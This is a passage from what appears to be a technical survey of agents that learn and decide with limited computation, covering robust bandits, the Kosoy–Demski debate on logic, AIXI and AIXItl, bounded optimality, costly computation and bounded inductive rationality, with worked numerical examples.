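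Mathematically, the agent is playing a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. The opponent represents the agent's caution about uncertainty that the agent can't express as a probability. Kosoy stresses that the opponent need not exist.

### Learning which partial model is true

In the urn example, the agent already knows a true partial model. Kosoy's thesis also introduced a problem in which the agent has to learn one. She called it the imprecise bandit, and later papers call it the robust bandit. In bandit problems, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions called arms.

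Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as a game between a learner and an adversary. At the start, the adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis gives each arm a set of distributions over outcomes. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis gives to x.
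3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for arm x, and V* the highest value of v(x) for any arm. The regret is then

R = T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

The benchmark is therefore an agent that knows the true hypothesis but doesn't know what the adversary will do.

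This benchmark is weaker than the usual ones. If the learner's only hypothesis is that the urn has between 40 and 60 red balls, V* is 45, and a learner that always takes the payment has no regret. If the urn has 60 red balls on every round, this learner gives up 15 dollars per round compared with always drawing a ball, and the regret bound doesn't count that loss.

A richer class of hypotheses reduces the problem. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that at least 55 balls are red. If 60 balls are red, both hypotheses are true, and the regret bound applies to each. The learner must then earn nearly 55 dollars per round in the long run, so it has to draw often enough to find out that drawing pays.

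The weaker benchmark lets Kosoy handle problems that the standard theories don't cover. In one of her examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day to reduce waiting times. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Ordinary bandit theory requires each setting to have a fixed average reward, but the settings here don't have one. Theories that allow an adversary usually need the reward to depend on the settings in a regular way, but drivers may suddenly change their route when a red light gets slightly longer. A partial model can specify the average total number of leisure trips without specifying how residents divide them.

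Kosoy proved that for a broad class of such problems, regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Over 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, so the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improved the bound for problems with many unknown quantities. If the hypotheses form a space of dimension Z, the bound now grows with Z rather than Z². Neither result came with an efficient algorithm.

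### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes are each the points of a ball of any dimension. The reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm with the average outcome, such as "the average numbers of beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8". The equations may leave many averages possible for the same arm.

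The solutions of the equations form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, which must also not be tangent or nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Otherwise, a point could almost satisfy the equations and still be far from every outcome that satisfies them exactly, so small errors could have large consequences.

The learner keeps a region of combinations of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible, and this region starts out tiny. The learner picks the arm with the best worst case in the region, plays it repeatedly and averages the outcomes. Because the region leaves out many real possibilities, the worst cases look better than they are, so the learner is optimistic about every arm.

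Optimism helps the learner whether or not it is justified. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the reward is at least what the learner expected, which is at least V* apart from a small error due to noise. If the average falls outside, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

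The learner may never find the true equations, but it doesn't need to. If the adversary never uses some of the outcomes it is allowed, not knowing about them does the learner no harm.

In a first version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds before checking the average. A block that leads to an enlargement can cost about n. In the other blocks, noise costs about 1/√n per round. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore about

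n + T/√n,

which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, n is 10,000 and so is each of the two terms.

The second version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough. It also takes outcomes outside the region into account when choosing an arm, with a penalty that rises with their distance from it. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the regret is about

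λ + T/λ.

The best choice for λ is √T, which makes each term 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T using their notes.

The hardest calculation is choosing the arm, because the learner has to maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum. A standard technique called duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximization. This problem involves only quadratic expressions and has a small, fixed number of constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time.

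No learner for robust bandits can guarantee regret much below √T. The ordinary linear bandit is a special case, in which the outcome is just the reward and each hypothesis fixes the average reward exactly, and every learner for that problem is known to have worst-case regret of at least about √T.

### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to this special case make it NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for the changed problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. Kosoy and Pathak prove NP-hardness for three changes that keep the rest of the setting the same, and for a fourth problem designed to separate learning from planning (finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known).

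| Change | Is planning already hard? |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball | Yes |
| The arms form a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, instead of a ball | Yes |
| The arm can change how strongly each part of the outcome counts in the equations | Yes |
| The arms are groups of people, and the reward depends on links between them | No, but learning is hard |

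In the cube example, each arm assigns every point in a network a number from −1 to 1. The guaranteed reward increases as the numbers at linked points differ more. The best arm therefore divides the points into a −1 group and a +1 group with as many links as possible between them. Finding such a division is a well-known NP-hard problem.

If planning is hard, learning is too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. Someone who knows the true hypothesis can simulate the learner against the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows, then choose the arm the learner pulled in a random round. If the learner's regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best one.

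The fourth example shows that the reverse is false. Suppose a hidden group of k people all know one another. On each round the learner picks k people, sees a complete list of who knows whom, and gets a reward equal to the fraction of pairs in its chosen group who know each other. Planning is trivial, because anyone who knows the hidden group can pick it for a reward of 1. But if the list is the same every round, a learner with low regret has to find k people who all know one another, and finding such a group in a large network is NP-hard.

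Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Without this requirement, a very slow learner could qualify by postponing its calculations until so many rounds had passed that its running time looked reasonable by comparison. Its average loss would still tend to 0, but extremely slowly.

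These results support part of Kosoy's position. An efficient agent needs no logical language to learn to act well in a world it could not simulate. But this works only in a narrow case. The probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the first change in the table is natural. The traffic example is also outside the efficient case, because the possible light settings form a box and waiting time is not a linear function of them.

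Actions in bandit problems also have no lasting consequences, since the arm chosen in one round doesn't change which outcomes are possible in the next. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds extend to some problems where actions change the environment's state, but again without efficient algorithms.

### An agent with a computer attached

Nothing in a robust bandit corresponds to thinking about mathematics. Kosoy sketched a proposal for that, called "Turing reinforcement learning", in the exchange with Demski. An agent that learns from rewards is connected to a computer and can ask it to run any program for a limited time. The agent's prior assumes that the computer's answers are consistent, but doesn't include a system for proving theorems.

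The agent's partial models can refer to programs. For example, a model might consist only of the claim that a certain machine always pays out when program P prints a 1. The agent can then run P before deciding whether to play. It can decide which programs are worth running and when, whereas an ordinary learner has to spend computing time on every hypothesis in a fixed set.

Kosoy gave an example of how such an agent could benefit from thinking. Suppose a short but slow program P₁ describes part of the environment, and a much longer program P₂ gives the same outputs quickly. The agent can learn from a few observations that P₁ fits, because P₁ is short, but P₁ may take too long to run when a decision is due. Learning directly that P₂ fits would take far more observations, because P₂ is long.

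The agent can instead use its free time to run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. This takes computing time but no observations of the environment. By combining "P₁ describes the environment" with "P₁ and P₂ agree", it can act as well as if it had learned about P₂ from experience. Because the agent relies on tests rather than a proof that the programs agree, it could be wrong about inputs it hasn't tried.

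In 2019 Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details. She has since developed it under the name "metacognitive agents", and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a talk on the subject. A hypothesis now describes the physical environment and the outputs of programs together. Like the plausible worlds of logical induction, it may allow impossible combinations of outputs, as long as they meet weak consistency conditions that an agent can check efficiently.

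The newer work also clarifies what the benchmark for regret should be. Kosoy compares the agent with one that knows the true hypothesis about the environment and the programs, but still has to run programs to find out what the hypothesis leaves open. Counting only what the agent could achieve without the computer would be too easy a benchmark, because it would give the agent no reason to run programs. Comparing the agent with one that already knows the output of every program would be too hard, because it brings back logical omniscience and an efficient agent usually can't come close.

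So far this work consists mainly of definitions, sketches of algorithms and conjectures. One conjecture is that there are always more mathematical patterns to learn. An agent that has learned a true hypothesis about programs should always have a better one left to find, which it couldn't reach just by memorizing finitely many more outputs. Kosoy thinks this is very probably true but has not proved it. The theorems about robust bandits don't cover agents with an attached computer, so the part of her programme meant to replace logic has much less support than the part about partial models.

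### Demski's case for logic

The 2019 exchange began with Kosoy's view that an agent can judge partial models by their predictions and doesn't need logic. Demski replied that one could also ask whether an agent needs predictions. An agent ultimately wants reward, so it could judge strategies only by the rewards they bring. But it would then miss a great deal that it could learn about the world by watching before it has to act.

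Demski argued that logic could help in a similar way. An agent can invent puzzles, work out the answers and discover which ways of thinking are reliable before it observes the situation where it will need them. For example, a player that knows the rules of chess can improve by exploring imaginary games, so its progress is limited by time to think rather than the number of real games. He expected that any agent that does well on its first attempt at such a task has practised in some way like this.

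He also argued that a theory of rational agents should explain how people judge the likelihood of unproved mathematical statements. He saw logical induction as a large step forward because it gave a standard for doing this well. Its algorithm is infeasible, so people must be doing something else, and he took this as a sign that there is more to understand.

Kosoy agreed that practising on computations is valuable, and offered Turing reinforcement learning as a way to do it without formal logic. She was not convinced that logic itself has a meaningful connection to reward. She said that natural models show how prediction helps an agent do well. She knew of no such models for logic, though she would be interested in being proved wrong. She considered the argument that an agent needs proofs to learn about programs that take too long to run, but doubted that using proofs would achieve anything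 feasible that a simpler approach without logic could not.

She had a similar reply about agents that can read each other's source code. She would repeatedly pair up agents from a large population to play games, and let them learn from experience how to reason about code instead of having them prove theorems about each other.

They tested their views on a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a slower predictor. The predictor simulates the agent and copies the choice it expects, but the simulation fails if the agent runs programs that need more computation than the predictor has. Kosoy argued that over many rounds, her agent could learn a partial model in which the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no such programs. Under this model, meeting those two conditions guarantees the reward for mutual cooperation, so the agent would come to cooperate.

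Demski was more interested in an agent that meets such a predictor only once. He suggested that the agent could practise on smaller, similar problems while thinking, and so learn that it does better by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be accurate the first time, since it would have to learn that too.

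### What would settle the disagreement

By the end, they both rejected the idea of an agent that compares complete models of the world. They agreed that learning theory should set the standards, that agents can gain from practising on computations, and that logical induction is not a feasible algorithm. They still disagreed about whether formal logic adds anything beyond running programs, and whether a theory of rational agents has to explain how people judge conjectures.

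A theorem comparing the regret of two kinds of learners could settle the first question. Both kinds would have the same computing time and experience, but one would have sentences and proofs built in, while the other could only run programs and learn from the outputs. It would strongly support Demski's view if every efficient learner without built-in logic had much higher regret in some natural class of environments. A proof that some efficient program-running learner always comes close to the best logical learner would support Kosoy's view.

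The second result looks more likely, at least if the learners have plenty of time, because a search for proofs is a program. An agent with a computer can run such a search and notice that whenever it proves that two programs agree, they agree on every input tested. The rules for checking proofs in PA are short, so the agent should need few tests before it relies on them. It would then use logic as a tool, without needing a logical language for its beliefs. Built-in logic could still save the agent the time it takes to learn this, which matters most in the cases that interested Demski, where the agent has to do well on its first attempt.

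The second question is about what a theory should explain, so no theorem about reward can settle it. An agent could have very low regret in every environment anyone cares about without an opinion on Goldbach's conjecture. Demski would still want to know why mathematicians' opinions about such conjectures are often sensible. Kosoy's metacognitive agents might eventually help explain this, because their hypotheses already cover the outputs of programs that nobody has run.

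## Agents that decide with limited computation

An agent often has to act before it can finish a calculation that affects its decision. Suppose it must choose between 60 cents and a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing if it is 0. By standard Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then take the better option. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that an agent can't follow this advice if it can't do the calculation. If it can't predict the digit better than a coin toss, it should presumably take the 60 cents.

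Four lines of work on decisions with limited computation differ on whether the agent needs a probability for the digit to respond to this offer, and on who has to do the mathematics.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent whose computing power is unlimited. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and print observations and rewards. As in the Solomonoff mixture, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its history so far, and follows the policy p (a rule that gives an action for every possible history) with the highest value of

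2^(−ℓ₁) V(p, q₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) V(p, q₂) + …

where q₁, q₂, … are the remaining programs and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would receive from q over the rest of the agent's life.

For example, suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, with relative weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If action A leads to a total reward of 5 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. If action B leads to 2 and 10, its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so AIXI takes A.

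This definition takes into account the lengths of programs but not their running times. Hutter gives the example of a coded message that anyone can read after splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Finding the factors may be extremely slow, but the instructions are short, so the task is easy for AIXI. Similarly, once AIXI has learned that the ticket pays according to π, it knows the digit. AIXI is logically omniscient about programs, although it has no sentences about mathematics.

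Hutter expects AIXI to be the best possible general agent, but he proves only that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent that always takes the same action also has it. Any other policy must take a different action after some series of observations. Some computable environment produces exactly those observations and then gives reward only for the action the agent always takes, so the other policy does worse there.

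A more demanding standard requires the agent, in every computable environment, to eventually do almost as well as any agent could from its current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent meets this standard. A weaker version requires the shortfall to vanish only on average over time. Some agents meet it for certain ways of discounting future rewards, but the one the paper describes is not computable.

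AIXI also isn't part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. They study a version that uses the Solomonoff mixture to predict its own actions along with its observations. If the reward always repeats the agent's last action, this version can fail to learn the rule, just as the mixture can fail when every second bit repeats the one before. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose actions that cause this failure. They prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, but note that it still has unlimited computing power.

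### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action.

Hutter applies these limits to whole decision-making programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. He chose programs because limiting the hypotheses about the environment would leave the agent planning by brute force. In chess, such an agent would play at least as well as any brute-force player within the limits, but those players are poor.

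Without a further rule, AIXItl could select a useless program just because it reported an expected reward of a billion. AIXItl therefore admits a program only with a proof that, in every possible history, the reward it reports is no higher than the expected reward of following it, calculated with AIXI's weights. This is easy to prove for some programs. For example, a program can run the hypotheses about the environment for a million steps and report only the weighted reward it has found so far. If rewards are never negative, further steps can only add to this total, so the reported reward is never too high.

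The procedure has a preparatory stage and a routine that it repeats for every action:

1. Go through all strings of L bits and keep those that prove of some program that it never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. For each action, run every remaining program for t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.

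The preparation takes about L² × 2ᴸ steps, and each action takes about t × 2ˡ. If programs are up to 100 bits long and each gets one second, a single action would take about 4 × 10²² years. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the preparation would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Realistic programs and proofs would be far longer.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof. But the theorem compares claims rather than rewards, so AIXItl can reject a program that acts well, if little can be proved about its actions, and choose a worse program with a higher provable claim. Switching between programs can also reduce performance, because one program may be unable to continue a strategy another has started, as when a chess player takes over someone else's game.

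Suppose AIXItl is almost certain that the ticket pays according to π. A program that takes the 60 cents can justify a claim of nearly 60 cents. A program that takes the ticket can only justify a claim of almost nothing, because nobody knows a short proof about such a remote digit. AIXItl therefore takes the money. It would also take 10 cents over the ticket, which is too cautious when the digit should be treated like a coin toss.

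Proofs are more useful in Kosoy's case, where one program is short and slow and another is long and fast. A program can count the reward expected under the slow one without running it if there is a proof that the two agree.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, want a standard of rationality that real machines can meet. They reject calling an agent rational if it would eventually reach the right choice, because a chess program that meets this definition might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They also reject requiring an agent to choose the best calculation for each decision, because choosing the calculation also takes time and may be harder than the decision itself.

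Russell and Subramanian's alternative is bounded optimality. For a machine M and a set of environments with known probabilities, the value of a program is the average utility that results when M runs it in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value than the agent's own. Such a program always exists, because M can hold only finitely many different programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(67,108,864) programs, and at least one of them has the best average score in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which.

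They do find the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should run only the second procedure.

Now suppose the next letter arrives at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine uses the best result it has by then. The third procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first and then the second is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better.

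Exact optimality is hard to prove for larger sets of programs, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically optimal if speeding up its machine by some constant factor is enough for it to do at least as well as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

This version makes it possible to build one program that doesn't need to know its deadline in advance. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. For any time T of at least 1 second, one of these deadlines lies between T and 2T, and running every program up to that one takes less than 4T in total. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore has a result by time T at least as good as the best program for deadline T would produce on the original machine.

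A designer can also learn the procedures from trials. If each learned procedure's value is within 0.02 of the best for the same running time, and each estimate of that value is off by at most 0.01, the resulting program's value is within 0.04 of the optimum. Russell and Subramanian show that, for suitable classes of procedures, a limited number of trials gives such accuracy with high probability.

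The definition of bounded optimality does not refer to beliefs. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, whether or not it thinks. The best program may have incoherent probabilities or none, so the theorem that no program can compute coherent probabilities does not rule out a boundedly optimal agent.

But somebody still has to know the mathematics to choose the best program. If the only environment is the offer of the ticket, the best program prints the right choice. It is one of two very short programs, and a designer who doesn't know the digit can't tell which. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may then face the same difficulties.

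### Paying for computation

Another approach makes the agent's utility depend on the computation it does. In *Algorithmic Rationality* by Halpern and Pass (2014), the agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on the program's output and on a measure of complexity, such as running time.

The main example uses a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. The agent wins 2 for saying correctly whether the number is prime and loses 1,000 for a wrong answer, or it can play safe and receive 1. Computing time is also deducted from the payoff. The deduction is zero for giving a fixed answer and 2 for running any program that tests the number. About 2.9% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so the average payoffs are roughly as follows.

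| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer correctly | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Always answer "not prime" | 0.971 × 2 − 0.029 × 1,000 = −27 |
| Always answer "prime" | 0.029 × 2 − 0.971 × 1,000 = −971 |
| Play safe | 1 |

The agent should play safe. If a wrong answer cost only 20, it should always answer "not prime", for an average of about 1.4.

This calculation depends on the agent choosing its program before it sees the number. For any particular number, the best program prints the right answer without testing anything, just like the best program for the ticket. Halpern and Pass do not count the computation needed to find the best program. They assume that the agent already knows this program, which they think is appropriate for players with enough experience.

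*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) represents uncertainty about a particular number by letting the agent assign probabilities to "impossible" states, including states in which a composite number counts as prime. Each state also specifies how long each program takes and what it outputs. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) uses the same method for an agent's beliefs about a program's speed and accuracy.

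Suppose a correct answer pays 10, passing pays 1, and running a program for more than about a million steps costs 10. The agent is sure that its program is accurate, but gives it probability f of finishing in time. The expected value of running the program is 10f, so the agent should run it if f is above 1/10. For the ticket, the agent can give probability 1/2 to the states in which the digit is 1, skip the calculation and take the 60 cents.

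The framework can also assign a value to information that only saves computation. Suppose a valuable secret is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. An agent that learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, so this information has no value under the usual definition. But it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and Halpern and Pass define a value of computational information that takes this into account.

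A game that has an equilibrium in standard theory can lose it when players' payoffs are reduced for the computation they use. In rock-paper-scissors, the only standard equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If the reduction is larger for choosing at random than for playing a fixed move, each player does better with the best fixed reply to the other's strategy. But no pair of fixed moves is stable, so Halpern and Pass conclude that this game has no equilibrium.

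One objection to using impossible states is that this treats an unfinished calculation as a random event. Running the same deterministic program again can't give a different result, as tossing a coin again can. An unfinished calculation can also provide evidence. If an agent finds that a large odd number is not divisible by 3, 5 or 7, its probability that the number is prime should rise from 2.9% to about 6.3%. An agent can choose probabilities that respect these connections between calculations, but the framework doesn't require it to. Halpern and Pass explain how to act on beliefs about unfinished calculations, but leave open which beliefs are reasonable. Logical induction restricts those beliefs, but only in the long run.

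### Recommendations and promises

Oesterheld and colleagues try to set a standard for choices without first assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims to do well in the current round, regardless of how its choice affects later rounds.

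A hypothesis is a method that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent takes the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total, over all its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. If the promise is 0.9 and the agent gets 0.2 in a test, the record falls by 0.7.

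The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. No overestimation: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. Coverage: for every hypothesis in a chosen class, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record in the rounds of rejection tends to minus infinity.

One test can lower a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis has to test it infinitely often, unless the hypothesis never predicts a higher reward than the agent already expects.

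Neither condition is enough alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always taking the worst option and estimating its reward correctly. It can satisfy coverage by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can predict a higher reward. An agent that meets both conditions must earn the rewards that reliable hypotheses predict.

### An honest hypothesis and a boastful one

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, but each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time.

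Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6 and the other always gives 0.2. One hypothesis recommends the first option and correctly estimates its reward at 0.6. Another recommends the second option and overestimates its reward at 0.9. Both hypotheses start with a budget of 1 and get an allowance of 0.1/t in round t.

| Round | Honest bid | Boastful bid | Reward | Boastful budget afterwards |
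|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.2 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.6 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.6 | 0.483 |
| 11 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.6 | 0.602 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.2 | 0.208 |

The boastful hypothesis wins the first round and loses most of its budget. It then needs ten rounds of allowances before it can outbid the honest one again. After its second failure it cannot do so until round 629, and after its third until about round 34,000.

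Each of these tests lowers its record by 0.7, so the record tends to minus infinity and the agent may keep rejecting it. The honest hypothesis promises exactly the reward it delivers, and the agent's estimate never falls below 0.6, so the agent never rejects it. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the agent makes three bad choices and earns an average of 0.5988 per round. Its estimates exceed its rewards by a total of about 1.5, or 0.0015 per round.

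### How much computation the agent needs

The auction works for any list of computable hypotheses that a program can generate. If every hypothesis on the list runs within some time limit, the agent needs that much time multiplied by a factor that must grow without bound but can grow extremely slowly.

However, the agent can't cover every hypothesis that runs within the agent's own time limit. If it could, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without testing it. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to choices, and it implies that the learner must again lie outside the class it learns from. The argument applies whenever the agent keeps facing rounds in which it has at least two options and estimates its reward at less than 1.

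### Betting on digits of pi

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a known amount xₜ or a ticket that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises a reward of exactly xₜ. Taking the known amount always pays xₜ, so from some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ.

Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, about half of them are 1s in any set of rounds it might select for tests. The hypothesis's record then rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ.

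Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must earn at least 0.6 per round in the long run, which requires taking the ticket when xₜ is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any payoffs that no selection method within the agent's computing limits can distinguish from random.

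An agent of this kind can treat a digit as an even bet without assigning a probability to any mathematical sentence. But its only attitudes to mathematics are the rewards it expects from its options, and nothing makes these estimates coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could add the coherence that logical inductors reach in the limit.

### Offers that depend on the agent's choice

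The standard also applies when the reward depends on a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. For a boundedly rational inductive agent, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises a reward of 1/2, which that option always pays. The agent must therefore earn at least 1/2 on average, so it learns to take the first option almost always.

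In this example, the option the agent doesn't take always looks better by 1/2, so a standard based on regret would count the agent as a failure. Oesterheld and colleagues think such standards can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 3/4, but B would have paid 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes B has no regret but gets only 1/4.

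### Two agents in a game

When two such agents play each other in every round, each must receive at least its maximin payoff in the long run, which is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that this is almost the only constraint on their long-run behaviour. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of agents converges to a pattern as close to it as you like.

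For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The maximin payoff is 0.25, because defecting guarantees at least that much. Two agents can nevertheless cooperate in nearly every round. Each always estimates its reward at 0.5, which is below its average reward.

The agents can keep cooperating despite a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1, if they test it only in rare rounds in which the other player also defects. Each test then yields 0.25 instead of 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.75 and the agent can go on rejecting it. Fear of later retaliation plays no part, since each agent cares only about the current round. The construction relies on the players coordinating their tests, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that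 it is likely.

### Guarantees in the limit

These results about earnings and games describe the long run. An agent that takes the worst option in each of its first million rounds can still meet both conditions. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should accept a single offer of the ticket for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and argue that no theory could give practical odds for a question like Goldbach's conjecture, or show how best to spend ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

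The other proposals have guarantees that hold sooner, but these rest on stronger assumptions or establish less about what the agent will earn.

| Proposal | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What the agent can believe about mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited computation and a computable environment | Pareto optimality, from the first step | The output of every program |
| AIXItl | Time to check 2ᴸ possible proofs and run up to 2ˡ programs per action | The highest provable claim, at every step after the preparation | Whatever short proofs and calculations establish |
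| Bounded optimality | A given machine and known probabilities for environments | The best average result for that machine, from the first step | Nothing in particular; the designer needs the knowledge |
| Costly computation | Known costs and a probability for every state, including impossible ones | The best expected payoff by the agent's own probabilities | Anything, with no standard for choosing the probabilities |
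| Bounded inductive rationality | An endless series of decisions with observed rewards | Average rewards that match reliable promises, only in the limit | Estimates of what its options will pay |

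## What do computable models lose?

Most of the agents in the previous section make decisions without beliefs about mathematical sentences. But critics of limiting agents to computable models say that such agents might be unable to believe a mathematical conjecture, to recognize a world that no program could generate, or to learn everything that a computer can learn.

### Believing that there is no counterexample

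An agent whose hypotheses are programs can form beliefs about Goldbach's conjecture by watching the machine from the first section, which prints a 0 for each even number that passes the test and a 1 for each that fails. The agent can predict, for example, that the first million bits will all be 0. The conjecture is that every bit will be 0, which adds nothing anyone could check beyond such finite predictions, because any counterexample would also refute one of them.

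The agent can still become confident of the conjecture, just as it can of the law that all ravens are black. Suppose it starts with probability 0.1 that the machine will print 0s forever, and divides the other 0.9 among the possible positions of the first 1, giving 0.45 to the first bit, 0.225 to the second, and so on. After ten 0s, its probability for the conjecture is about 0.99. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the Solomonoff mixture's predictions converge in the same way for every computable source, and they do so for the whole infinite future, not just for the next bit.

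Programs handle general laws better than some logical priors do. An agent with Demski's logical prior can accept every finite prediction of a law and still doubt the law itself. Countably additive probabilities on data streams rule this out, because the agent must give "every bit will be 0" the limit of the probabilities it gives to the finite predictions.

Claims that no finite observation could refute are harder. Suppose another machine prints, for each number n, a 1 if n and n + 2 are both prime and a 0 otherwise. The twin prime conjecture is then the claim that there will always be another 1, which is compatible with any finite string. After enough data, the mixture (once rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1) gives nearly all its probability to the sequence the machine prints. It therefore gives the conjecture a probability close to 1 if it is true and close to 0 if it is false.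 But nobody could work out this probability from the mixture's predictions without knowing what the favoured programs do over an infinite time, which is the original question.

### Mathematics as data

A more general approach is to turn mathematical facts into bits and let the agent look for patterns in them. What it learns depends on the encoding.

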